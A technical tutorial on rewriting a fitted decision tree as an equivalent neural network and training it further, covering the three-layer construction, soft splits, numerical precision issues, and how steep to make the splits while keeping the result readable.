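# Converting Decision Trees into Trainable Neural Networks While Keeping Them Interpretable

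## Why convert a decision tree, and what makes it readable

A decision tree makes predictions through a series of simple tests, where the outcome of each test determines the next one. People can follow its predictions by hand, which makes trees popular in high-stakes settings. A neural network makes predictions by computing many weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights in small steps until the predictions fit the data. Networks are often more accurate than a single tree, but hardly anyone can tell from the weights how a network reaches a decision.

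A fitted decision tree can be rewritten as a neural network that gives the same answers, and that network can then be trained further. The tree that supplies the layout and initial weights is called the reference tree, and the resulting network is called a tree-initialised network. The extra training often improves accuracy, but it can also undo the properties that made the tree readable.

### How a tree predicts

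Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives the example of a small tree for bank credit. The test at the top, or root, checks whether the applicant already has a loan with the bank. If so, the tree predicts refusal. If not, an account balance below 10,354.5 also leads to refusal. The remaining applicants get the credit only if they are older than 26.5.

Each of these tests is a split, and the number it compares a feature with is the threshold. A leaf is an end point that holds a prediction, and a path is the sequence of splits from the root to one leaf. The credit tree has three splits, four leaves, and a depth of three, which is the length of its longest path. All its splits are axis-aligned, meaning each tests a single feature. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold.

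In *Neural Random Forests*, Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016) define a regression tree (a tree that predicts a number) geometrically, as a division of the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The prediction in each box is the average outcome of the training examples in it. In symbols, t(x) = Σ λₗ · 1{x ∈ Rₗ}, where Rₗ is the box for leaf l, λₗ is its prediction, and 1{x ∈ Rₗ} is 1 if the input x lies in the box and 0 otherwise.

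Standard algorithms such as CART and C4.5 fit trees greedily. They pick the split that best separates the outcomes, divide the data, and repeat on each part. This shortcut is reasonable because finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard, and no fast general method is known (Blockeel, Devos and colleagues, 2023, *Decision trees*). But a greedy algorithm never revisits an early choice. Marton gives an example using data on one-year survival after a heart attack. A score for the motion of the heart wall gives the best first split, but a considerably better tree tests for fluid around the heart first and then applies a different wall-motion threshold in each branch.

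### How a network predicts and learns

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function: a = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). *Designing neural network architectures for pattern recognition* (Kubat, 2000) describes two common activation functions. The hard one outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum z grows. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

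A single neuron can compute a split. With a weight of 1 on the balance, 0 on every other input, a bias of −10,354.5 and a hard activation, it switches on when the balance exceeds the threshold of 10,354.5. Converting a whole tree builds on this equivalence.

Training uses a loss function, commonly the mean squared error, to measure how far the predictions are from the correct answers. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂J/∂w, where J is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes these rates efficiently by working backwards from the output layer. Training usually takes many passes through the data. Kubat gives the example of 1,000 weights, 100,000 training examples and 10,000 passes, which makes 10¹²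 weight updates.

### Why gradient descent fails on a tree

Gradient descent needs a loss that responds to small changes, but a tree's loss does not respond to small changes in its thresholds. Suppose the credit tree refuses an applicant with a balance of 10,000 whom it should have approved. Lowering the threshold from 10,354.5 to 10,300 moves it in the right direction, but the applicant still falls below it and is still refused, so the loss stays the same. The prediction changes only when the threshold reaches 10,000. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) explain in *GradTree* that a hard split is a step function, so its gradient is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. The choice of feature raises a similar problem, since there is nothing halfway between testing the balance and testing the age. The leaves are less of a problem because the loss varies smoothly with their predictions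 once these are numbers rather than class names.

The usual remedy is a soft split, which replaces the step with a sigmoid and gives each branch a share between 0 and 1. With the balance in thousands, the upper branch's share is the sigmoid of the balance minus the threshold. The applicant with 10,000 has a share of about 0.41 in the upper branch. Lowering the threshold by 100 raises that share to about 0.44, which changes the loss, so gradient descent can adjust the threshold. Inputs close to a threshold have the most influence on it, because the sigmoid is steepest there and almost flat far away.

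Training does not require soft splits. *GradTree* keeps hard splits when it computes predictions and treats them as smooth only when it computes gradients. Most work on converted trees still uses soft splits, even though an input then travels partly down both branches.

### Reasons for converting

One reason to convert a decision tree is the shape of its decision boundary, the line that separates inputs with different predictions. Axis-aligned splits produce boundaries that look like stairs or boxes. Biau and colleagues note that these suit some data but not others, particularly when features are strongly correlated, because a tree needs many small steps to approximate a diagonal boundary. In a survey of models that combine trees and networks, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) also observe that hard splits give an input no way to recover from a wrong turn, and that a tree's lower splits are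 based on small fractions of the training data and tend to overfit. Soft splits ease both problems because every example contributes to every leaf.

A decision tree's box-like boundaries can be an advantage over smooth ones for data in tables, where features often have natural cut-off points. Marton trained a network on simulated credit data in which loan status was always 0 or 1. The network treated values between 0 and 1 differently from one another, whereas the tree only separated the two groups.

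Joint training is a reason to convert a tree whatever the shape of its decision boundary. A tree is often one component in a chain, with some data transformation before it and perhaps another model after it. In *Making Classical Machine Learning Pipelines Differentiable*, Yu, Amizadeh and colleagues (2019) argue that fitting such components one at a time is suboptimal because it ignores the final error of the whole chain. If every trainable component is a network, backpropagation can adjust them all together. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a similar reason to convert, since many of its leading methods require gradients.

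Yu and colleagues also point out that a converted tree no longer depends on the objective it was originally fitted to. An organisation can train it further with a different loss function or on newer data, without refitting it on the old and new data combined. Adding trees to correct the errors of existing ones would also adapt the model, but would make it larger, while the converted network stays the same size.

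The remaining reason is that a tree gives training a good starting point. An ordinary network begins with small random weights and a layout that somebody had to guess. A tree-initialised network begins with roughly the tree's accuracy, and the tree also determines the number of neurons. *Initializing Neural Networks using Decision Trees* (Banerjee, 1994) tested how much this matters on three small datasets. It compared trees fitted with C4.5, networks built from those trees and then trained, and networks with the same layout but random initial weights. The error rates on new examples were as follows.

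| Dataset | C4.5 tree | Same layout, random start | Converted tree after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 8.5% | 4.56% | 3.88% |
| Thyroid gland | 8.2% | 4.37% | 3.68% |
| Glass identification | 28.3% | 29.94% | 27.57% |

On the iris and thyroid data, most of the improvement over the tree came from using a network at all. Initialising the network from the tree added a smaller gain and cut the number of training passes by more than half, from 320 to 140 on iris and from 1,500 to 700 on thyroid. On the glass data, the randomly initialised network did worse than the tree. The converted network beat the tree by less than a percentage point, but took 1,000 passes, against 800 for the randomly initialised one. Banerjee reported each network at the number of passes where its error was lowest, which makes the networks look somewhat better against the tree. But he tuned the training settings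 of the randomly initialised networks for each dataset and left those of the converted network fixed.

Tree-based models can also be turned into networks without copying weights, by training a network to imitate them. In *Neural Network Conversion of Machine Learning Pipelines*, Sung, Silovsky and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks to imitate random forests, which are large collections of trees that vote, on 100 tasks. They tried 600 network configurations per task and kept the best. The network did at least as well as the forest in 55% of tasks, and the median difference was practically zero, but a few bad failures pulled the networks' average down to 2.66% below the forests'. Imitation brings most of the practical benefits of having a network, but no neuron corresponds to a particular split or leaf, so readers can't trace a tree's decisions in the network.

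### Early work

The idea of building a network from a tree dates from around 1990. Li and colleagues describe Sethi's "entropy nets" as having one neuron for every split, one for every leaf and one for every class. Brent (1991) already called the general idea "by no means new". Banerjee presented training the network after conversion as his own contribution, arguing that earlier conversions had only matched the tree's accuracy. This seems too strong, because by Li and colleagues' account Sethi's group had already given the neurons smooth activations and trained every layer except the first. Ivanova and Kubat (1995), in *Initialization of Neural Networks by Means of Decision Trees*, started by observing that a network's performance is sensitive to its layout and initial weights, and that an approximate logical description of the target can help with both. Interest faded as networks grew deeper,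 because a tree maps naturally onto only a few layers. Biau and colleagues and Yu and colleagues later revived the approach for collections of trees.

The reverse task is extracting a tree from a trained network, and TREPAN, from the 1990s, was an early method for it. The extracted tree approximates the network's predictions, whereas conversion starts with a tree and transfers its splits to a network.

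### Four properties of a readable tree

Blockeel and colleagues trace the interpretability of trees to the fact that each prediction results from a relatively short series of tests. They also separate several things that people mean by the word: understanding the full model, understanding aspects of it such as which variables matter, understanding a single prediction, and understanding the reasoning process behind a prediction. A small tree like the one for bank credit allows all of them. It does so because it has four properties, which can serve as a checklist for any network built from a tree:

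1. Each split tests one feature against a stated threshold.
2. Each input follows one path.
3. Each leaf holds one prediction.
4. The whole is small enough to read.

A loan officer can check whether a balance is at least 10,354.5, explain the test to an applicant, or object that the threshold is too high. Nothing in gradient descent keeps the test in that form. If the zero weights on the other features are free to change, the split may become a test of a weighted sum of balance, age and loan status. Such an oblique split may still be intelligible with two features, but it is not with thirty. Marton cites the view that people struggle with explanations that involve more than three dimensions at once.

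The single path makes the explanation complete. An applicant refused for a low balance does not need to know about the age test, which played no part in the decision. With soft splits, the network multiplies the shares along each path to get a weight for each leaf, and the prediction is the weighted sum over all leaves. For an applicant with no existing loan, a share of 0.41 on the favourable side of the balance test and, say, 0.8 on the favourable side of the age test, three leaves contribute even if the loan test stays hard: approval gets a weight of about 0.33, refusal on balance 0.59 and refusal on age 0.08. Marton notes that reporting only the leaf with the largest weight makes individual predictions easier to interpret but leaves the model as a whole no clearer.

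A leaf may hold a class, a number or a fixed set of class probabilities, as long as its content is the same for every input that reaches it. Model trees lack this property by design because they store a linear formula in each leaf, so two inputs in the same leaf can get different predictions. A converted network can also lose it, even if its splits are unchanged. If the neurons that represent leaves take intermediate values, or several are active at once, the output is a blend that no leaf of the reference tree contains.

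Many decision trees are too large to read even before conversion. Each additional level can double the number of leaves, so a full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 splits. A person can still check any one of its predictions with ten tests, but nobody will take in the whole tree. Banerjee's trees had fewer than 25 nodes, and he warned that a tree with over 100 internal nodes could produce a very large network. Forests are even harder to read because their predictions combine the outputs of many trees. Blockeel and colleagues still consider random forests highly interpretable as regards which variables matter and how the reasoning works, but reading a whole forest is impractical. A forest therefore has much less readability to lose in conversion than a small tree, and accuracy gains from forests are weak evidence about what a small tree can gain while staying readable.

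## Building a network that computes the same function as the tree

As the bank credit example showed, a single neuron, or unit, can compute one split. To reproduce a whole tree, a network must also identify the leaf the splits lead to and return its prediction. Biau and colleagues give each of these three steps its own layer, in a design that goes back to Sethi. The network has two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) however deep the tree is.

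### The three layers

A tree with K leaves has K − 1 splits, because a tree without splits is a single leaf and each split replaces one leaf with two.

The first layer has one unit for each split, with a weight of 1 on the tested feature j and a bias of −t, where t is the threshold. Each unit outputs +1 if xⱼ − t is positive and −1 otherwise. An output of +1 means the input takes the right-hand branch ("yes"), and −1 means it takes the left-hand branch ("no"). Every unit runs on every input, including units for splits that the input would never reach in the tree.

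The second layer has one unit for each leaf. Each unit takes inputs only from the splits on its leaf's path, with a weight of +1 where the path turns right and −1 where it turns left. The bias is −ℓ + ½, where ℓ is the length of the path. Each unit also outputs +1 if its total is positive and −1 otherwise.

The output layer is a single unit with no activation function. Its weight on each leaf unit is half the leaf's prediction, and its bias is half the sum of all the leaf predictions. In symbols, with τ(z) equal to +1 for positive z and −1 otherwise:

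- Split k: uₖ = τ(xⱼ − tₖ)
- Leaf l: vₗ = τ(Σ bₖₗuₖ − ℓₗ + ½), where the sum runs over the splits on the path and bₖₗ is +1 or −1
- Output: Σ ½λₗvₗ + ½ Σ λₗ, where λₗ is the prediction of leaf l

### Why exactly one leaf unit fires

For each split on a leaf's path, the weight from the split unit to the leaf unit encodes the branch that the path takes, and the split unit's output encodes the branch that the input takes. Their product is +1 if the branches match and −1 if they differ.

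If the input violates m of the ℓ conditions on the path, the products add up to (ℓ − m) − m = ℓ − 2m, and the bias brings the total to ½ − 2m. This total is ½ if every condition holds and at most −1½ if any condition fails. A leaf unit therefore fires, meaning it outputs +1, exactly when the input satisfies every condition on its path. Biau and colleagues state a looser bound of −½ for when a condition fails, which is enough for the proof.

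At least one leaf unit must fire for any input, because starting at the root and following the branch given by each split unit's output always leads to a leaf whose path conditions the input satisfies. No two leaf units can fire together, because the paths to any two leaves diverge at some split, where one path requires an output of +1 and the other −1, and the split unit can output only one of these values for a given input.

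Leaf l contributes ½λₗ(1 + vₗ) to the output. This equals λₗ if the leaf's unit fires and 0 if it does not, so the network returns the prediction of the one active leaf.

### A worked example

Consider a tree with two features and three leaves. The root tests whether x₁ > 0.5. If not, the tree predicts 10 (leaf A). If so, a second split tests whether x₂ > 0.3, and the tree predicts 40 if not (leaf B) and 20 if so (leaf C). These are all the weights of its network:

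| Unit | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 1 on x₁, 0 on x₂ | −0.5 |
| Split 2 | 0 on x₁, 1 on x₂ | −0.3 |
| Leaf A | −1 on split 1, 0 on split 2 | −0.5 |
| Leaf B | +1 on split 1, −1 on split 2 | −1.5 |
| Leaf C | +1 on split 1, +1 on split 2 | −1.5 |
| Output | 5 on A, 20 on B, 10 on C | 35 |

For the input (0.6, 0.35), the split units compute 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05. Both are positive, so both units output +1. The totals at the leaf units are then:

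- Leaf A: −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so it outputs −1.
- Leaf B: 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, so it outputs −1.
- Leaf C: 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it outputs +1.

The output unit computes −5 − 20 + 10 + 35 = 20, which is the tree's prediction.

Two split units can produce only four combinations of outputs, so a short table covers every possible input.

| Split 1, split 2 | Total at A | Total at B | Total at C | Output |
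|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 10 |
| −1, +1 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 10 |
| +1, −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 40 |
| +1, +1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 20 |

In the first two rows, the tree never reaches split 2, but the network computes it anyway. The result makes no difference, because leaf A ignores split 2 and the failed condition at split 1 keeps leaves B and C off.

Most of the possible connections in such a network have zero weight. A full tree of depth 10 on 30 features needs 14,335 weights and biases, while a fully connected network with the same units would have 1,081,314. The number of connections the tree uses does not depend on the number of features, which Biau and colleagues consider a major computational advantage.

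### Two variations on the numbers

*Random Forests versus Neural Networks* (Massiceti, Krull and colleagues, 2016) and *Object Recognition from very few Training Examples for Enhancing Bicycle Maps* (Reinders, Ackermann and colleagues, 2017) use a bias of −ℓ + 1 instead of −ℓ + ½. The total is then 1 for the right leaf and at most −1 for any other, which puts the cut-off midway between the two cases. With hard activations the result is the same, but once the splits are soft, the right leaf's total can drop further before it reaches the cut-off.

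The other variation concerns the output layer. With leaf outputs of +1 and −1, this layer adds half of every leaf value and then subtracts almost all of it again. Because computers store numbers to limited precision, subtracting two nearly equal sums loses digits. Lutz, Arnould and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Tree-based Initialization for Neural Networks*, measured the resulting error on Airbnb prices. The average error grew exponentially with the depth of the tree but stayed relatively small, except when they chained many layers of forests together. They suggest an extra layer that maps −1 and +1 to 0 and 1. Massiceti and colleagues and Reinders and colleagues avoid the problem without an extra layer by giving the leaf units outputs between 0 and 1. In the example, the output weights would then be 10, 40 and 20, with no bias.

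### Other ways to combine the conditions on a path

The leaf unit tests whether all the conditions on a path hold by adding them up and applying a threshold. Several other formulas give the same answer when every condition is either true or false, but they give different answers when soft splits assign each condition a value s between 0 and 1. The difference depends mostly on the total shortfall d, which is the sum of 1 − s over the conditions on the path.

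**Thresholded sum.** In the coding from −1 to +1, a share of s becomes an output of 2s − 1, so the total at the leaf unit is ½ − 2d. If the splits are soft but the leaf units stay hard, a leaf fires only if its total shortfall d is below ¼. The bias of −ℓ + 1 raises this limit to ½.

Yu and colleagues code the splits as 0 and 1 and compute the sigmoid of Σs − ℓ + ½, which equals the sigmoid of ½ − d. This separates the leaves only weakly, giving 0.62 to a leaf whose conditions all hold and 0.38 to a leaf with one failed condition. Multiplying the sum by a large number before applying the sigmoid widens the gap, and replacing the sigmoid with a step function makes the separation exact.

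**Rectified sum.** *TreePIN²* (Wang, Sun and Chen, 2026) combines the conditions one at a time. If h is the activity of the path so far and q is the share of the next condition, the new activity is ReLU(h + q − 1), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each step subtracts the next condition's shortfall, 1 − q, and an activity that reaches zero stays there, so the result for the whole path is max(0, 1 − d), where d is the total shortfall. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operation, known in logic as Łukasiewicz conjunction, to convert trees written by people.

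**Product.** This formula multiplies the shares along the path, as in the bank credit example.

The table compares the four on a path with five conditions.

| Formula | All shares 1 | All shares 0.9 | All shares 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded sum, recoded to 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid of a sum | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Rectified sum | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

The product is never lower than the rectified sum, and the gap between them matters most on long paths. If five conditions each hold to 0.8, the input seems to match the leaf fairly clearly, yet the rectified sum is 0, as if the input had missed the leaf altogether.

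Another advantage of the product is that the leaf weights add up to 1, so the prediction is always a weighted average of leaf values. Suppose that in the three-leaf example the conditions x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3 have shares of 0.9 and 0.8. The product gives leaves A, B and C weights of 0.1, 0.18 and 0.72. The rectified sum gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to only 0.9. If all three leaves predicted 20, the product would return 20, but the rectified sum would return 18. Wang and colleagues rescale the outcomes to have a mean of zero before training, so the missing weight pulls their networks' predictions towards the average outcome.

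Wang and colleagues also warn that a ReLU unit can get stuck at zero, where it passes back no gradient. A product passes a gradient back to every condition unless other shares on the path are zero, but it needs a special kind of unit because it is not a weighted sum followed by an activation function. The other three formulas use ordinary units. Wang and colleagues spread the rectified sum over as many hidden layers as the tree has levels. The closed form shows that a single ReLU unit per leaf could compute the same value in one layer, so the extra layers affect only what the network can learn afterwards.

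Because of these differences, agreement measured with one formula does not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues tune the softness of their splits using products, then build the network with rectified sums. They acknowledge that the tuning puts no limit on the network's error.

*A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving* (Nakandala, Saur and colleagues, 2020) presents Hummingbird, a tool that runs trees on software and hardware designed for neural networks. One of its methods, useful only for prediction, uses three matrix multiplications that closely resemble the three layers above. The first, followed by a comparison with the thresholds, marks each split with 1 if the input goes left and 0 if it goes right. For each leaf, the second adds the marks at splits where the path to that leaf turns left and subtracts the marks where it turns right. The result equals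 the number of left turns on the path only if the input follows that path, so an equality test identifies the leaf the input reaches. The third multiplication looks up that leaf's prediction.

An equality test has no useful gradient, but Hummingbird does not need one because it does not train the trees further. This method takes extra computation because it evaluates every split in the tree instead of only those on one path, so Nakandala and colleagues use it mainly for shallow trees or small batches of inputs. A trainable network of the kind Biau and colleagues describe requires the same extra computation.

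### One unit per split or two

Banerjee builds two units for each split, one for each answer. His example splits a feature X at 2.5. The unit for X < 2.5 has a weight of −5 and a bias of 12.5, and the unit for X ≥ 2.5 has a weight of 5 and a bias of −12.5. Each path then needs only positive weights, and the network can be read as a list of rules. Banerjee first removes redundant conditions. If a path requires both X > 3 and X > 5, only the second matters.

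Yu and colleagues object that using two units per split doubles the computation without adding anything. One unit is enough because a leaf on the "no" side can use 1 − s instead of s. With +1 and −1 coding, the leaf can use a negative weight instead.

Using a single unit also avoids two problems. First, with two units, training can move the two copies of a threshold separately. If X < 2.5 becomes X < 2.4 and X ≥ 2.5 becomes X ≥ 2.6, an input of 2.5 satisfies neither condition, so no leaf on either side fires. With a single unit, the two answers stay complementary wherever the threshold moves. Second, Banerjee's units all test whether a sum is greater than zero. At X = 2.5 both sums are zero, so neither unit fires even before training.

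Banerjee also adds weak connections of +0.025 or −0.025 between all units in neighbouring layers that the tree leaves unconnected, so that training can strengthen them. In his example, such a connection from the second feature, Y, makes the split on X slightly oblique before training begins, moving the threshold by 0.005 for each unit of Y. This shift is harmless when Y is around 1, but it reaches 5 when Y is 1,000. These differences fit Banerjee's description of the initial network as performing almost as well as the tree.

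### Classes, forests and categories

To predict classes instead of a number, the network needs one output unit for each class. If the leaves store class proportions, the weights from a leaf to the output units are those proportions, as in the networks of Reinders and colleagues. The same method works for leaves that store any other list of numbers. Massiceti and colleagues, for example, use three output units to predict a position in space.

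If only the most common class in each leaf matters, each leaf can have a weight of 1 to the output unit for that class and 0 to the others. Banerjee makes each output unit a logical OR of the leaves for its class, but a sum gives the same result because exactly one leaf is active for any input.

Many classification networks end with a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, scores of 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the network predicts the right class but gives it a probability of only 0.73, even if every training example in the leaf belonged to that class. Storing the logarithms of the leaf's proportions as weights fixes this, because the softmax of those logarithms returns the proportions. Zero has no logarithm, so a proportion of zero needs to be replaced with a tiny positive value.

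A forest uses the same kinds of layers as a single tree. Each tree becomes its own block of split units and leaf units, with zero weights between blocks, and all the blocks share the output units. Reinders and colleagues multiply the output weights by 1/T, where T is the number of trees, so that the output is the average of the trees' predictions. Boosted trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are converted in the same way, except that the output units add the predictions instead of averaging them. The number of units grows in proportion to the total number of splits and leaves in the forest.

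The construction assumes numerical features, so a test such as "region is north" must be translated. Banerjee numbers the categories and replaces the test with two conditions, which check that the input's number is above a threshold just below north's number and below a threshold just above it. One-hot encoding is more common. It gives each category its own column, which is 1 for inputs in that category and 0 for all others. The test then becomes "the north column exceeds 0.5", an ordinary axis-aligned split. A test for several categories, such as "north or east", needs a weight of 1 on each of their columns. This weighted sum is still easy to read because at most one of the columns can be 1.

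Lutz and colleagues instead number the categories and treat the numbers as an ordinary feature. The conversion is just as exact, but a threshold groups categories by the arbitrary order of their numbers.

### Ties and rounding

The proof assumes that the tree and the network always place an input on the same side of a threshold. In practice, they can place it on different sides when it is equal to or very close to the threshold.

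Conventions differ for ties, where an input equals the threshold. Biau and colleagues send the input right, and Lutz and colleagues send it left. In the example, the tree tests whether x₁ > 0.5, so the input (0.5, 0.35) goes left and gets 10. If the activation function returned +1 at zero, as in the version of Biau and colleagues, the network would predict 20. Using the tie rule of the software that fitted the tree prevents this mismatch. Ties may never appear in the training data, because CART puts each threshold midway between two neighbouring training values, but they can appear in new data. If the training values on either side of a split were 0.4 and 0.6, a new value of 0.5 would equal the threshold.

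Rounding causes similar disagreements when an input almost equals a threshold. Neural network software usually stores numbers in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, while much statistical software uses 64 bits. *Float precision at split boundaries*, a page in the documentation of tidypredict, a tool that rewrites models as formulas and database queries, describes a model whose software stored the threshold 6.226 as 6.2259998. That software also rounds the input, so it treats 6.226 as equal to the threshold and sends it left. A 64-bit program sends the same input right because 6.226 is greater than 6.2259998.

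Some software mixes the two precisions. For example, scikit-learn rounds each input to 32 bits before comparing it with the threshold (*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX*), so a converter has to do the same.

Such errors are rare but can be large, because an input that takes the wrong branch gets the prediction of a different leaf. *Issues when switching to float*, from the documentation of ONNX, a format for moving models between systems, demonstrates this with an example designed to fail. A regression tree of depth 10 used features that were whole numbers before rescaling, and converting it to 32 bits changed one prediction by 191. Rescaling in 64 bits in both systems, and rounding to 32 bits immediately before the tree during both fitting and conversion, reduced the largest difference to 0.00002.

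Networks usually train best on standardised features, but rescaling is a common source of trouble in tree-initialised networks. If the network receives (x − μ)/s instead of x, each threshold t must become (t − μ)/s, and rounding may move a value near the threshold to the other side. Fitting the tree on the rescaled features, already stored at the network's precision, avoids the problem.

Nakandala and colleagues measured how often such mismatches occur. They converted three kinds of tree collection, with 500 trees each, on six datasets, and counted an output as a mismatch if it differed by more than 10⁻⁵. Nine of the 18 conversions had no mismatches. In the worst case, a random forest predicting types of forest cover, 0.8% of records differed. The largest difference across all 18 conversions was 0.086. A single tree has fewer thresholds where a mismatch could occur, but a wrong branch can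 affect its output more because no other trees contribute to the result.

### The check to run before training

Before training, the network should be tested with hard activations and the same numerical precision as the tree, and its output should match the tree's on every input. The proof guarantees this for a correctly built network, so the test serves to find mistakes in the construction.

Massiceti and colleagues code a left turn as −1, but their published formula gives leaves on the left a weight of +1 and leaves on the right a weight of −1. This is presumably a misprint, since they also write that the signs match for the active leaf. In the example, a network built from the printed formula would predict 10 for the input (0.6, 0.35), because leaf A would fire instead of leaf C.

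If the tree is small, the network can be checked against it for every case. For each feature, it is enough to test every threshold, one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, and one value beyond each end. The example has one threshold per feature, so combining three values of x₁ (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) with three values of x₂ (0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) gives nine inputs that cover every case, including ties. The bank credit tree, with one threshold on each of its three features, would need 27 inputs.

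The number of combinations grows too fast to test them all for larger trees. A tree with 1,023 splits spread evenly over 30 features would need about 10⁵⁵ inputs. A practical substitute is to run all the available data, at least one input for every leaf, and three inputs that reach each split, with values just below, exactly at, and just above its threshold.

The comparison should cover the leaf each input reaches as well as the prediction, since an input can reach the wrong leaf and still get the right prediction. It should also confirm that exactly one leaf unit fires for each input. Any connections added for later training, such as Banerjee's weak ones, need to be zero during the check. Any remaining mismatch means the construction contains an error, unless the input lies close enough to a threshold for rounding to explain it.

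Once the network matches the tree on a set of test inputs, its hard activations can be replaced with soft ones. Running the same inputs again before training shows how much the softening alone makes the network disagree with the tree. Without this check, that disagreement would look like an effect of training.

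## Choosing how soft the splits are before training

Softening a hard split with a sigmoid requires choosing a slope. The upper branch's share is σ(α(x − t)), where σ is the sigmoid, x is the feature value, t is the threshold and α is the slope. A steep slope keeps the network close to the original tree, but gradients are close to zero except very near the thresholds. A gentle slope gives useful gradients over a wider range, but it makes the network's predictions differ from the tree's before training starts.

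### What a steeper slope costs

A hard split sends an input that lies 0.1 above the threshold entirely to the upper branch, while a soft split sends only a share s of it there. The table shows this share at different slopes α, and how fast it changes as the threshold moves. That rate equals α · s · (1 − s), and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by it before the signal reaches the threshold.

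| Slope | Share of the upper branch | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.0000004 |

The threshold trains fastest at a slope of about 15. For an input at any other distance z from the threshold, training is fastest at a slope of about 1.5/z. At that slope, 82% of the input goes down the correct branch and 18% down the wrong one, whatever the distance.

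Biau and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both train with Adam, which eases the problem a little. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a gradient that is small for every input can still move a threshold. But a steep slope also gives inputs near the threshold much more influence than the rest. At a slope of 200, an input 0.01 from the threshold has about fifty million times the influence of one 0.1 away, so a few training examples next to the threshold determine where it moves.

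A different function can also slow the decline. Marton considers the sigmoid's gradient suboptimal and instead uses a softsign, z/(1 + |z|), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At z = 10 its gradient is about 90 times the sigmoid's, but the share is only 0.95. This is harmless in Marton's method, which predicts with hard splits, but a network that also predicts with soft splits would copy the tree less closely.

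### The three-leaf example with soft units

Biau and colleagues soften their network with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and so matches the −1 and 1 coding of their units. The split units compute tanh(γ₁z) and the leaf units tanh(γ₂z), where z is the unit's total. A tanh slope of γ corresponds to a sigmoid slope of 2γ, so slopes from papers that use different functions need converting before they can be compared.

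In the three-leaf example, the input (0.6, 0.35) gives totals of 0.1 and 0.05 at the two split units, and the tree predicts 20. With both slopes at 100, the split units output 1.0000 and 0.9999, the leaf units output almost exactly −1, −1 and +1, and the network returns 20.

With both slopes at 1, the split units output only 0.0997 and 0.0500. The totals at leaves A, B and C become −0.600, −1.450 and −1.350, and the leaf units output −0.537, −0.896 and −0.874. The network returns 5(−0.537) + 20(−0.896) + 10(−0.874) + 35, or about 5.7, even though every leaf of the tree predicts at least 10.

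The output falls this low because the leaf weights, ½(1 + v) for a leaf output of v, no longer add up to 1:

| Split slope γ₁ | Leaf slope γ₂ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both slopes at 1, the weights sum to 0.35, and the largest belongs to leaf A, which the input does not reach in the tree. In the last row, the split units are so soft that no leaf's total gets above zero, so the steep leaf units switch every leaf off.

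The network in the first row copies the tree but can hardly train. Leaf C computes tanh(50), which a computer rounds to 1, so the computed gradient is exactly 0. Training on this input can still adjust the output weights, but not the splits or paths. In 32-bit arithmetic, a split receives a gradient only from inputs within about 0.007 of its threshold.

### Feature scale, distance and depth

How soft a split is depends on the units of its feature as well as its slope. In the bank credit tree, an applicant with a balance of 10,000 had a share of 0.41 in the upper branch when the balance was in thousands and the slope was 1. With the balance in single units, the same slope gives a share of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. The age test would still be very soft, with a share of 0.62 for a 27-year-old. If a feature is divided by some number, its slope must be multiplied by the same number to keep the split unchanged.

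Biau and colleagues nevertheless found in preliminary experiments that rescaling the data made little difference, and kept the original values. This may be because their split slope of 100 puts most inputs on the flat parts of the curve with or without rescaling. The data's units matter more when the slope is gentler.

Even with standardised features, one slope may not suit every split, because the data lie closer to some thresholds than to others. One split may fall in a wide gap between two groups of examples, while another cuts through a dense cluster. A slope steep enough to send almost all of each input down one branch at the first split can leave most inputs at the second divided between both branches.

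Deeper trees also need steeper splits, because the shortfalls add up along a path. Suppose a network uses the rectified sum and the correct leaf should keep an activity of 0.9. Each condition then needs a share of 0.95 on a path with two splits, 0.98 with five and 0.99 with ten. For an input 0.1 from every threshold, these shares require slopes of about 29, 39 and 46, respectively.

### How the two layers should compare

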